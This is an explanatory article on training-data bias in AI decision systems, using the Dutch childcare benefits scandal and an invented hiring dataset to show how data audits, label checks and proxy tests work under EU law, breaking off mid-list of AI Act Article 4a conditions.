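# Training-data bias and fundamental rights in AI systems: how data audits work and what they can and cannot establish

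## What training-data bias is and which rights it can affect

Training-data bias is a systematic distortion in the examples from which an AI system learns. Employers use AI systems to rank job applicants, banks use them to score borrowers, and public agencies use them to choose which benefit claims to review. These systems learn from records of earlier cases. If the records leave out part of the population, or contain past prejudice or clerical mistakes, new decisions can reflect those faults. When the people disadvantaged share an ethnic origin, a sex or a disability, the decisions may also breach their fundamental rights.

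### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state covers part of parents' childcare costs. It pays in advance and checks later, which leaves the scheme open to abuse. Politicians pressed for tougher action from 2011, especially after a criminal gang registered Bulgarians at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. In 2013 Toeslagen, the benefits arm of the tax authority, began running a risk classification model on applications for childcare and rent benefits before each monthly payment.

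In *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) reconstructed how Toeslagen's risk model for childcare benefit worked. The model compared each application with past examples on a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery, and gave it a risk score between 0 and 1. One indicator was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. Not holding it raised the score, but never enough on its own to trigger a check. The model ignored second nationalities, so a parent with a Dutch and a Moroccan passport counted as Dutch. Toeslagen dropped the indicator for childcare benefit in October 2018, when it no longer predicted anything.

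Files with a high score went to an official, who knew neither the score nor the reason for it. New claimants waited for their money, sometimes for months. Officials asked for documents, and until the end of 2019 they applied the rules so strictly that they could stop the benefit and reclaim it over a missing piece of information or a small unpaid part of the parent's own contribution. The Ministerie van Financiën (finance ministry) admitted in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), that some parents lost money because Toeslagen had filed their papers badly.

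Debts then grew rapidly. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable to the children of one mother from whom the tax authority had reclaimed large sums over eight years, partly by docking her rent, health and child benefits. The judges called the case exceptional and declined to extend the ruling to all affected children, Blik op nieuws reported in *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. Other families went through divorces, and some lost custody of their children, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The state has compensated 44,000 people, but officials told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of them were not really victims, which the ministry did not explicitly deny. The budget for the whole operation is heading towards 12 billion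 euros, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

Most of the harm in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal seems to have come from the rules and the way officials enforced them, while the model steered certain people towards that treatment. Amnesty International, in *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), blamed the model's design for false fraud accusations against tens of thousands of parents. The benefits agency's own figures, in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), suggest a smaller role. The model picked nearly 93,000 applications from more than 80,000 people, and officials cut or stopped 60 to 70 percent of them. But the state has recognised only about 5,500 of those people as victims of the scandal, a minority of all victims even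 if NRC's sources are right. The mother in the Hague case first had to repay money for 2007, six years before the model existed.

### How a model learns from records

A training dataset might be a table of 10,000 old applications, one per row. The columns hold what the agency knew at the time: income, hours of care, distance to the nursery. A final column holds the label, "correct" or "incorrect", which an official entered after checking the file. A learning algorithm searches for the combination of columns that best reproduces the labels, and the resulting model scores new applications that nobody has checked.

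Toeslagen's model followed this pattern. If applications from parents living more than 10 kilometres from the nursery contained mistakes more often, the software could set a cut-off at that distance. Indicators that separated correct from incorrect examples more sharply got more weight, and some values lowered the score. Most applications were rated low risk, with an average score of 0.05 and over 90 percent below 0.2.

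This procedure does not check whether a label is true or why a column correlates with it. Suppose officials had wrongly marked many single mothers' files as incorrect. Single motherhood would then become a useful predictor, and the model would look accurate when tested against those same labels.

Deleting a sensitive column may not help either, because other columns, called proxies, can carry the same information. Toeslagen's model also used the age of a person's citizen service number to work out how long they had been in the Netherlands. Someone who arrived at thirty has a much newer number than someone of the same age who was born there. In a second *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), the Ministerie van Financiën conceded that this indicator was also linked to nationality.

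### How bias gets into the data

Training data can reflect past discrimination even when the records are accurate. If an employer promoted men over equally good women for years, a model that learns to predict promotion from its records will favour men.

Sometimes a group is barely there. A bank with 50,000 loan records from people born in the country and 80 from recent immigrants will get a model fitted to the first group. It may err far more often on immigrants while its overall accuracy looks fine. Amnesty International has made a complaint along these lines about Serbia's benefits system, where "unrepresentative data" reinforces existing discrimination, according to The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?*

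Faulty measurement means that a data column does not record what its heading describes. On a May 2018 scorecard that the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens obtained, the nationality indicator either added 8 points to an application or subtracted 1. It also added 8 points when nationality was missing or unknown, so a gap in the register counted against a parent as heavily as a foreign nationality did.

Labels are biased when they record somebody's judgement or an office routine instead of the fact they are supposed to capture. In the Dutch case, the agency sampled 100 childcare benefit applications that the model had selected and officials had then stopped. Officials had written to 92 of the applicants for documents and received no complete answer from 88. The law required a reminder before stopping the benefit, but the files showed a reminder in only 6 of those 88 cases. Toeslagen fed the applications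 it had checked back into the model as new examples, so an "incorrect" label may often have meant that the applicant had not fully answered a letter. If parents with weak Dutch answered fewer letters, the label would have marked them as risky whether or not they were entitled to the money.

Another problem is that some outcomes are known only for people who were selected. A bank learns whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. Fraud checks can create a similar gap. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, and each group has 50 faulty applications. Officials check 400 randomly chosen applications in group A and 100 in group B, and find 20 faults and 5. Anyone who counts the unchecked applications as correct will conclude that group A's error rate is four times as high, at 2 percent against 0.5. Counting only the checked applications gives the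 true rate of 5 percent for both groups.

That repair depends on random checks, and officials mostly check the files that look suspicious. The Ministerie van Financiën told parliament that the model's first examples came mainly from applications staff had already assessed by hand, and that later ones included applications the model had selected. Toeslagen also added some randomly chosen applications over the years. The nationality indicator lost weight as the model received more examples of correct applications from non-Dutch parents. The ministry suggested that better guidance, some of it in other languages, may have helped these parents make fewer mistakes. The early examples may also have exaggerated the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch parents.

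### Statistical bias and unlawful discrimination

Statisticians call data biased when they deviate systematically from the population or quantity they are meant to represent. Lawyers ask whether someone suffered a disadvantage connected with a protected attribute (a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination) and whether that disadvantage was justified. Data can meet one test without meeting the other. For example, a dataset that rounds every journey to the nursery up to the next five kilometres is statistically biased but probably wrongs no protected group.

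The more important case is the reverse, where the data support a correlation but using it is still discriminatory. Staff at Toeslagen, the Dutch benefits agency, had the impression that applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes, and for some years the data supported this. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, still ruled the indicator discriminatory and did not need to dispute the correlation. Toeslagen could have used a better and less intrusive measure of entitlement, which was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, EU nationality with registration in a Dutch municipality, or a valid residence permit. Because it had this option, it could not justify singling out everyone who wasn't Dutch. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly in its 2011 Test-Achats judgment, when it struck down the exemption that let insurers use actuarial statistics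 to charge men and women different premiums.

EU equality law recognises two main forms of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination arises when an apparently neutral rule puts people who share a protected attribute at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A model that scores people on ethnic origin falls under the definition of direct discrimination. If a model instead scores people on how long ago their citizen number was issued, it looks neutral, and someone challenging it on grounds of ethnic origin would normally have to argue indirect discrimination.

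The EU's Race Equality Directive covers racial and ethnic origin but expressly excludes differences of treatment based on nationality. The Dutch privacy regulator therefore relied on the Dutch constitution and on human rights treaties, which it read into the duty of fair processing under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It found too little evidence of racial discrimination. Two years later, *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022), by the Dutch human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, examined how Toeslagen's working methods affected people of foreign origin. Parents of foreign origin were eight times as likely to be suspected of fraud, according to the trade publication Nextens. The two findings are compatible because the regulator had asked whether Toeslagen used nationality in order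 to sort people by ethnicity, or could foresee that result, while the institute looked at whom the fraud hunt as a whole had affected.

### The rights at stake

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. Childcare benefit is a national scheme, but the GDPR governs the personal data it uses, so the Charter applies to the profiling of claimants. The Charter affects private employers and lenders mostly through legislation such as the GDPR and the equality directives.

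Article 21 of the Charter prohibits discrimination on grounds that include sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability and age. Article 8 protects personal data, requires that it be processed fairly and for specified purposes, and gives people the right to see their data and have errors corrected. Toeslagen built its risk scores to find faulty applications, then used them in fraud investigations and in an inquiry linked to terrorist financing, as the Ministerie van Financiën reported in 2022. Article 7 protects private and family life, and a family that loses its income or its children after a wrongful clawback has suffered a direct interference with that right.

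Two further rights concern procedure. The right to good administration, under Article 41, includes a hearing before an adverse measure, access to one's file and a statement of reasons. The article covers only EU institutions, but the Court of Justice holds national authorities to the same general principle when they apply EU law. An official who does not know why a model selected a file can hardly explain the selection to the parent. Article 47 guarantees an effective remedy before a court. The applications that the Dutch model selected led to 3,700 objections and 334 appeals, few compared with the tens of thousands of cuts. Many of those cuts may have been correct, but parents who did not know they had a risk score could not contest it.

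Most of these rights can be limited. Governments may check benefit claims, and may use software to choose which ones to check, provided the interference is authorised by law and proportionate to its aim.

### Data, outputs and decisions

Anyone who suspects that such a system discriminates can test the training data, the model's outputs, or the decisions people actually receive. Finding no discrimination in one of these is only weak evidence that the others are free of it.

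A data audit is a documented examination of where a dataset came from, whom it covers, who set the labels and which variables might be proxies. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits, to examine their data for bias. Such an audit needs records, and Toeslagen had documented none of its training runs before March 2016. The tax authority told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that it had used the nationality indicator since 2013, but the regulator could not confirm this.

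Outputs are what the model produces for new cases, here the scores and the ranking. Auditors can test them without seeing the training data, by comparing people with high scores to everyone else. The Ministerie van Financiën compared the roughly 79,000 people whom officials had checked on the model's advice with all benefit recipients, and found that single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented. Benefit size, rather than bias, explains part of the skew, because low earners receive the largest benefits. The ministry had already accepted in 2021 that it could not rule out bias in the rest.

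Decisions come after the score, and staffing and office routines also affect them. Toeslagen set the number of checks by how many officials were available, so the same score could lead to a check one month but not the next. A separate filter removed files where a check would have interfered with an objection or complaint. An official then made the decision. An outcome audit examines this end of the process, where it looks at how people are treated once a system is in use.

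The agency's 2024 study was partly an exercise of this sort. Staff reviewed 2,400 files, half selected by the model and half through other kinds of check, and found no sign that officials had treated the model's selections more harshly. The evidence is uneven because the comparison group for rent benefit turned out to be unsuitable and the agency was investigating itself, although two outside professors reviewed the design and the results. If the findings are taken at face value, the inequality lay in who got checked, which a comparison of files after selection cannot detect. Officials did, however, flag 233 of 600 model-selected childcare applicants for special handling, against 186 of 600 in the comparison group. The flag sent every later application or change from that person to manual review, and the model's training examples came from manual reviews.

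## How a training dataset is audited, step by step

An auditor of training data first establishes what the model is supposed to do, then checks the dataset's origin, coverage, gaps, labels and variables, and finally writes a report. The order matters because later checks depend on earlier answers. For example, an auditor can tell whether a group is missing from the data only after deciding who should be in it.

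A hypothetical employer wants software to rank applicants for customer service jobs. The training data is a table of 10,000 past applications from two ethnic groups, A and B. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Past applications in the table | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of the real applicant pool | 70% | 30% |
| Recorded as "good hire" | 4,000 | 600 |
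| Employment history missing | 400 | 500 |
| Lives in the northern district | 800 | 1,200 |
| Lists a certain community association | 2 | 48 |

### Fixing the use and the groups at risk

The auditor first describes which jobs and applicants the decision covers and what happens to someone with a low rank. The auditor then uses this description to list the groups that the tool could harm, choose a population to compare the data with, and set limits beyond which the data fail. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) places this work at the start of a project, listing the identification of stakeholders, the choice of data sources and the acceptance criteria under "inception", before any design.

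Setting the thresholds before measuring the data stops people from adjusting them to fit the results. Someone who has already seen a score of 0.67 can easily decide that anything above 0.6 is fine. In its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, advises institutions to define a quality threshold in a written policy, then sample the dataset and measure it against that threshold.

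Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) argue in *The Gold in Bias* that bias has no meaning without a reference point. The employer's table might be suitable for forecasting how many applications arrive each March but unfit for ranking the applicants.

This step fails when the auditor doesn't think to check an affected group. An auditor who only compares group A with group B will not notice a problem that affects only women over 50 in group B. The auditor also has to know who belongs to each group, information that employers often don't record and that the law restricts.

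### Tracing where the data came from

Next the auditor collects database manuals, contracts with data suppliers and the recollections of the staff who filled in the records. The auditor usually writes this up as a datasheet. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed this format from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics and test results.

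Gebru and colleagues' datasheet is a long list of questions, grouped by stage: why someone created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it, how they cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for, who may receive it and who maintains it. Some bear directly on bias. Is the dataset a sample, and if so, of what? Is anything missing from individual records, and why? Did people report the data themselves, or did someone infer them? Are there tasks for which nobody should use the dataset? Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes/no answers and wanted people to answer by hand, partly to make them think about the data.

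In the example, the datasheet gives two facts that the table does not show. First, the applications date from before the employer began advertising on a job site that many B applicants use. Second, "good hire" means that the employer hired the person and a supervisor rated them good after a year. Everyone else is marked "no", including the people the employer turned away.

A datasheet is only as reliable as the people who fill it in. Gebru and colleagues say that it does not prove what a dataset contains, or that the data measure what they are supposed to measure. Completing one takes time and can expose a company to legal risk. When Gebru and colleagues tested their questions with product teams at two large US technology companies, the teams tended to avoid a separate section on legal and ethical matters, so the researchers spread those questions among the others. *Datasheets Aren't Enough*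 (2025) proposes a move towards automated scoring, using a structured form in which each answer needs a justification and a reference to the supporting passage. This makes answers easier to check, but any errors in the original documentation will carry over into the form. Documentation is often even worse for old datasets. At Toeslagen, the Dutch benefits agency, early training runs were undocumented.

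### Comparing the data with the people it should cover

Group B makes up 20 percent of the table but 30 percent of the real applicant pool, so its representation ratio is 0.20 divided by 0.30, or 0.67. Group A's ratio is 0.80 divided by 0.70, or 1.14. A ratio of 1 would mean that a group's share of the data matches its share of the pool. Chance can't explain group B's shortfall, because a random draw of 10,000 applications from this pool would include between about 2,910 and 3,090 from group B nineteen times out of twenty.

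The choice of reference population can hide underrepresentation. If B makes up 20 percent of the region's workforce and the auditor uses that as the reference, the ratio is exactly 1. For a tool that ranks applicants, the sensible comparison is with the people who will apply. But an employer with a bad reputation among B workers will get fewer B applicants, and a table that matches this applicant pool will still look representative.

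Even when headcounts match, the people counted can differ in other relevant ways. If nearly all the B applications came from new graduates, the model would learn little about experienced B applicants. The EDPS therefore recommends comparing the distributions of important variables in the training data with those in the data the system will process in use, and asking subject experts whether any relevant situation is missing.

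Underrepresentation may matter less than people assume. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) deliberately damaged seven well-known datasets and tested the models trained on them. They measured how much more often a model correctly identified people with a good outcome in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged one. Removing 80 percent of the disadvantaged group from the training data barely changed that gap. Removing the whole group clearly raised it in only two of eight comparisons. In one of these, where the model predicts high incomes from US census records, the gap between men and women rose from 0.08 to 0.21.

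Corrupting the labels did far more harm. Relabeling a fifth of the high-earning women in the training data as low earners raised the gap to 0.21, as much as leaving out women altogether. In several of the datasets, once the labels were slightly biased against a group, the model treated that group no worse, and sometimes better, when the group was left out of the training data than when it was included with those labels.

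The researchers tested mostly simple models on benchmark data and treated the original labels as correct, so the result may not hold everywhere. They warn against using it as an excuse to neglect inclusion. For the employer, though, it suggests that adding more B applications is not enough. Another 1,429 would bring the group to 30 percent of the table, but if only 30 percent of the new applications were good hires too, the added data would support the same conclusion.

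### Checking missing values by group

The auditor tabulates the rate of missing values for each variable and group, because an overall rate doesn't show differences between groups. Employment history is missing from 9 percent of the applications overall, but from 5 percent in group A and 25 percent in group B. The form may have required the registration number of a domestic employer, so people who had worked abroad left it empty. The auditor asks the staff who designed the form about any large difference.

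The way the developer handles the blanks can create new bias. Deleting incomplete applications leaves 7,600 from A and 1,500 from B, and B's representation ratio drops from 0.67 to 0.55. The EDPS mentions replacing faulty values with the average or the median as one way to repair them, but doing that here gives B applicants a work history that mostly reflects group A. If the blanks are left in, the model can use them as information, as Toeslagen's scorecard did with missing nationalities. Of the 900 applicants whose employment history is blank, 56 percent are from group B, so a missing value becomes a rough sign of group membership.

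The check for missing values finds only blank fields, so it misses the error if a clerk enters "0 years" for every foreign job. Searching for implausible values can catch some such errors (the EDPS's example is a birth date that makes someone over 100), but not this one, because zero years of experience is plausible.

Data on group membership may be missing, and more often for one group than another. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) points out that an audit then cannot establish who benefited and who was harmed. If the B applicants who decline to state their ethnicity are also the ones the employer treats worst, every figure in the audit will be too favourable.

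### Testing the labels

The label rate is the share of a group with the favourable label. It is 4,000 out of 8,000 in group A, or 50 percent, and 600 out of 2,000 in group B, or 30 percent. A model trained on this column will tend to rank B applicants lower. Whether that is unfair depends on what caused the 20-point gap, which the table cannot show.

*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) offers a simple model that shows why. Suppose each B applicant who deserved a "yes" had a fixed chance of getting a "no" instead. The recorded rate of "yes" labels is then the true rate multiplied by the share of deserved "yes" labels that were recorded correctly. A recorded rate of 30 percent could come from a true rate of 50 percent with 40 percent of the deserved labels lost, a true rate of 40 percent with a quarter lost, or a true rate of 30 percent with none lost. The auditor knows only the recorded rate,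 which isn't enough to determine both the true rate and the share of labels lost. *How to be fair?* (2024) also allows for undeserved "yes" labels, which adds a third unknown. More data with the same fault won't help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the same 30 percent.

More information about how the labels arose can help the auditor find the source of the gap. Suppose the hiring records show that the employer hired 5,000 people from group A and 750 from group B. Supervisors rated 80 percent of the hires in each group good (4,000 from A and 600 from B). The whole gap therefore comes from the hiring stage, where the employer hired 62.5 percent of A applicants and 37.5 percent of B applicants.

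Both explanations are still possible. Recruiters may have turned away 400 B applicants who would have done well. Or fewer B applicants may have had the language skills or experience the job needs, in which case the recruiters may have judged everyone by the same standard. The equal 80 percent doesn't settle the question either, because an average over everyone hired is weak evidence of how recruiters treated borderline candidates. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed, just as nobody knows whether the borrowers a bank turns down would have repaid. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) calls this the "selective labels problem".

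#### Relabelling a sample

The most direct test of a label is to have someone else assign it again without seeing the original label or the applicant's group. This need not take long. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) tested several sampling methods on 30,908 images with known corrections, 8.09 percent of which were mislabeled. Two of the methods typically needed about 1,400 to 1,500 checks to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points.

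A bias audit needs a separate error rate for each group, because an overall rate of 8 percent could mean 5 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B. The auditor therefore has to sample the "yes" and "no" labels separately within each group.

Wrong "no" labels are usually harder to find than wrong "yes" labels. When positives are rare, as in most fraud data, a reviewer can check a good part of the few flagged cases, but the missed ones are scattered among many correct negatives. Missed positives can also matter more. In the application described in *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), where an AI had labelled the records, correcting the missed positives removed all the bias in the final estimate, while correcting the false positives removed none.

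In the employer's case, no one can carry out this test, because the reviewers have only the CVs that the recruiters had and cannot tell from them whether an applicant would have been good at the job. They can say only whether they would have hired the applicant, which may expose inconsistent treatment. If they could identify good applicants, the test would be decisive. A random 100 of the 1,250 rejected B files should contain about 32 good applicants if the recruiters turned away 400, and none if the difference is real.

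#### Measuring agreement

When labels come from human judgement, the auditor can have two people judge the same cases. The percentage of cases on which they agree overstates their consistency, because some agreement happens by chance. If two reviewers each approve 30 percent of files at random, they will agree on 58 percent (9 percent where both say yes and 49 percent where both say no). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Reviewers with the same approval rate who agree on 85 percent of files score (0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

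Job ratings are not especially reliable by comparable measures. Researchers long put the reliability of supervisors' ratings at about 0.52, according to *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, meaning roughly half of the variation between employees' scores reflects something two supervisors would agree on. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) reports a higher figure, 0.68, for non-managerial jobs. Even so, whether an employee is labeled a "good hire" depends partly on which supervisor rated them.

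High agreement between supervisors doesn't prove that their ratings are fair, because two supervisors with the same prejudice will agree closely. An auditor can check the ratings for bias if an independent record shows which employees were actually good. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) adapts signal detection theory, a method from psychology that separately measures how well people distinguish good cases from bad ones and how readily they call a case good. If a supervisor demanded more of B employees before calling them good, the method would show a stricter threshold for that group. The paper also notes that fairness papers often acknowledge possible label bias but rarely measure it.

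Without such a record, some researchers train a model on the suspect labels and look for labels that differ from its predictions. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) applied this method to outlines people drew on images. In one dataset, the method flagged 27.2 percent of labels as suspect in one group and 13.9 percent in the other, before the researchers had added any errors. But the method gets weaker when the model learns the labellers' systematic mistakes, which is what happens when their prejudice is consistent. The paper treats its numbers as signs of possible bias, not as estimates of the true error rate.

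#### Asking what the label measures

A label can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. Social scientists call this a failure of construct validity, the construct being what one wants to measure, such as skill at customer service. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied the idea to computer systems. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) sets out their tests in a form an auditor could apply to the label "good hire". Does the label look plausible to people who know the job? Does it cover the whole job, or only the parts a supervisor sees? Does it correlate with other measures, such as customer complaints? Does it predict anything that matters, such as whether the person stays? Does it seem to reflect something else, such as getting on with the boss?

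The same gap appears in criminal justice, where a court wants to know whether someone will commit another crime, but the data record whether the police arrested them again. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) explains that a model can predict the recorded outcome well and the real one badly if the difference between them is not random, for instance because police patrol some neighbourhoods more, and that the real outcome is often too difficult or impossible to obtain. An auditor can then say what the label leaves out and recommend training on a better one if it exists.

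### Searching for proxies

Suppose the employer deletes the column that records whether each applicant belongs to group A or B. Sixty percent of B applicants live in the northern district, against 10 percent of A applicants. Assume that, within either group, living there makes no difference to an applicant's label. Then 360 of the 1,200 northern B applicants are labelled good hires, as are 400 of the 800 northern A applicants, so the rate for the whole district is 38 percent. Everywhere else it is 48 percent. A model trained without the group column will still learn to give lower scores to people from the north, who include most of group B and 800 people from group A.

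Even after the district is deleted, other variables, such as the school or the length of the commute, may still indicate a person's group. An auditor therefore needs to test how well the remaining columns together predict group membership. This requires the group column, so the auditor has to keep a copy even if the model never receives it.

#### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If an auditor knows only that an applicant has a 20 percent chance of belonging to group B, the uncertainty is −0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8, or 0.72 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The chance is 60 percent in the northern district and 10 percent elsewhere, which gives uncertainties of 0.97 and 0.47 bits. Their average, weighted by the number of applicants in each area, is 0.57 bits. The mutual information between district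 and group is therefore 0.72 − 0.57, or 0.15 bits, so knowing an applicant's district removes about a fifth of the uncertainty about their group.

An auditor can calculate this for every column and rank the columns by the result. The measure works for categories as well as numbers, and detects relationships that a simple correlation would miss. But ranking columns one at a time overlooks combinations. A job title and a graduation year may each reveal little about someone's sex or age, but quite a lot together.

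#### Predicting the protected attribute

The alternative is to train a model to guess the group from all the other columns at once. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) turned this into a formal test. The test scores the guesses by the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates in the two groups. Guessing "B" for everyone in the northern district is wrong for 10 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B, so its balanced error rate is 25 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

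They then connected this score to the 80 percent rule, a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Under this rule, a hiring process shows signs of disparate impact, roughly the American counterpart of indirect discrimination, if one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of another's. If a model selects a share β of group B and only just breaks the rule, it selects 1.25β of group A. Someone could then guess each person's group from the model's decisions, taking "selected" to mean A and "rejected" to mean B. The guess would be wrong for β of group B and 1 − 1.25β of group A, which averages to 1/2 − β/8.

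So if no method can guess the group with a balanced error rate that low, no model that selects at least β of group B can break the rule. With β at 30 percent, the threshold is 46.25 percent. The employer's table fails this test badly, because guessing the group from the district alone gives an error rate of 25 percent. A model that rejected everyone from the north would select 90 percent of A and 40 percent of B, a ratio of 0.44.

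Failing the test shows only that a model could discriminate using these data. Passing it does not rule out discrimination, because a weak guessing method may miss a pattern that a stronger hiring model later finds. Feldman and colleagues also note that the test is less informative when few people from the minority are selected. For an employer that takes 5 percent of B applicants, the threshold is 49.4 percent, which is hard to distinguish from guesswork. When they tried the test on three datasets, including exam results from a US Supreme Court case about firefighters' promotions, the only false passes were very close to the threshold.

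Ceccon and colleagues also measured proxies by how well a model could predict a person's group from the other variables. They found that biased labels do more harm when the group is easier to predict, since a model can hardly learn to treat a group worse if it can't tell who is in it. Their score is the probability that the model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the census income data, the score for sex was 0.93 and biased labels did a lot of harm. In the Compas data on reoffending in the US, the score for race was only 0.69 and the harm was small.

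#### Rare giveaways

Both methods measure averages, so they can miss a detail that identifies only a few people. Of the 10,000 applicants, 50 list a certain community association, and 48 of those 50 belong to group B. For those 48, the entry reveals ethnicity almost as reliably as stating it would. Yet its mutual information is only 0.01 bits, because it provides almost no information about the other 9,950 applicants. Guessing from this entry alone gives a balanced error rate of 48.8 percent, which passes the Feldman test. The entry can't shift the overall selection rates by much, but the software can still reject individual applicants because of it.

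In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026) found this kind of problem in the census income data. The entry "United States" for country of birth had higher mutual information with being Asian or Pacific Islander than "China", "India" or "Vietnam" did, although each of those three is much stronger evidence that a person belongs to that group. Sharma, who works at the online lender Upstart, proposes looking at the most revealing value of each variable instead of the average. The auditor calculates how many times as likely that value is in one group as in the other. People in group B are 6 times as likely as people in group A to live in the northern district, and 96 times as likely to list the association.

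The cut-off is a matter of judgement. With Sharma's illustrative limit of 19 times, only the association counts as a proxy; with a limit of 3, the district does too. Using the same limit for every group at least avoids the common mistake of flagging only values that make group membership 95 percent certain. Under that rule, a value has to be 19 times as common inside a group as outside it if the group makes up half the population, but about 614 times as common if the group makes up 3 percent, so small groups would get almost no protection. Very rare values may be flagged wrongly, since three people can share a hobby and an ethnicity by coincidence.

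Identifying a variable as a proxy is not enough reason to delete it. Years of experience may reveal someone's age and also matter for the job. Sharma notes that credit scores differ between ethnic groups in the US, yet lenders and their advisers generally accept them. The auditor should record how strongly each variable indicates group membership, what it contributes to the prediction, and whether a less revealing substitute exists. Someone with authority over the hiring process then has to decide which variables to keep.

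### Writing the report

The report should give enough detail for another auditor to repeat the work, including the version of the dataset, the reference population, the sample sizes, the limits set at the start and the result for each group, even for checks that found nothing. It should also show how much the results vary when the auditor repeats the same analysis, since training a model involves some randomness. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* recommends publishing this variation as a baseline, because otherwise readers may mistake it for an effect of missing group data.

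The label gap is the hardest part to word. An auditor can defensibly report that B applicants have a lower rate of "good hire", that the gap arises entirely at the hiring stage, and that the records cannot show whether the rejected applicants would have done well. Saying either that the data are biased against group B or that they reflect real differences would claim too much. Ceccon and colleagues accept the same limit for their own measures of data bias, since it may be impossible to tell corrupted data from data that correctly record a difference between groups.

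The auditor can still firmly advise the employer not to use the column to predict who will be good at the job. Of the 5,400 applicants with a "no", 4,250 never worked for the employer, so the column mostly records whom recruiters rejected. Training only on the 5,750 people it hired would give a label that better reflects job performance, with the same 80 percent success rate in both groups. But group B would then make up just 13 percent of the data, and the data would include no examples of the kind of applicant that recruiters had always turned down.

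## How auditors obtain demographic data and what EU law allows

Most of the checks in the employer example relied on a column recording whether each applicant belonged to group A or B. Many real organisations have no such column. According to *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), earlier surveys of fairness methods mostly assume that organisations have this data.

*Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) gives the example of a government office that pays students a smaller grant if they live with their parents. The office uses a model to find students who have registered a false address, with three inputs: type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. To check whether any of these is a proxy for ethnicity, the office needs to know its students' ethnicity. Published figures on ethnicity by postcode probably won't be enough, because they describe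 the general population rather than grant recipients. But the GDPR in principle prohibits the office from collecting its students' ethnicity.

### The ban in Article 9 of the GDPR

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which includes collecting and storing them. These are data on a person's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life or sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. The ban covers four of the six characteristics that EU equality directives protect: disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. It does not cover sex or age, so an auditor can compare men with women, or older applicants with younger ones, under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

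Inferring people's ethnicity, for example from their surnames, probably doesn't avoid the ban in Article 9 of the GDPR. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 9 also covers data that reveal a person's sexual orientation only indirectly, such as the name of their partner. The same reasoning would apply to ethnicity.

Two of the ban's exceptions matter here. The first is explicit consent, which people must give freely. A 2024 article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that a bank generally can't rely on a mortgage applicant's consent, because the applicant may feel they have to agree. The second exception covers a "substantial public interest", but it must be based on an EU or national law. That law must be proportionate, respect the essence of the right to data protection and contain specific safeguards. Van Bekkum knew of no national law in Europe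 that allowed testing AI systems for bias under this exception.

### Article 4a of the AI Act

The AI Act supplied the missing law in Article 10(5), which covered only providers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that develop such systems or have them developed. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but on 27 July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with Article 4a.

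Under Article 4a, providers of high-risk systems may use special-category data as far as this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. They must meet all six of these conditions, on top of the GDPR's other rules:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
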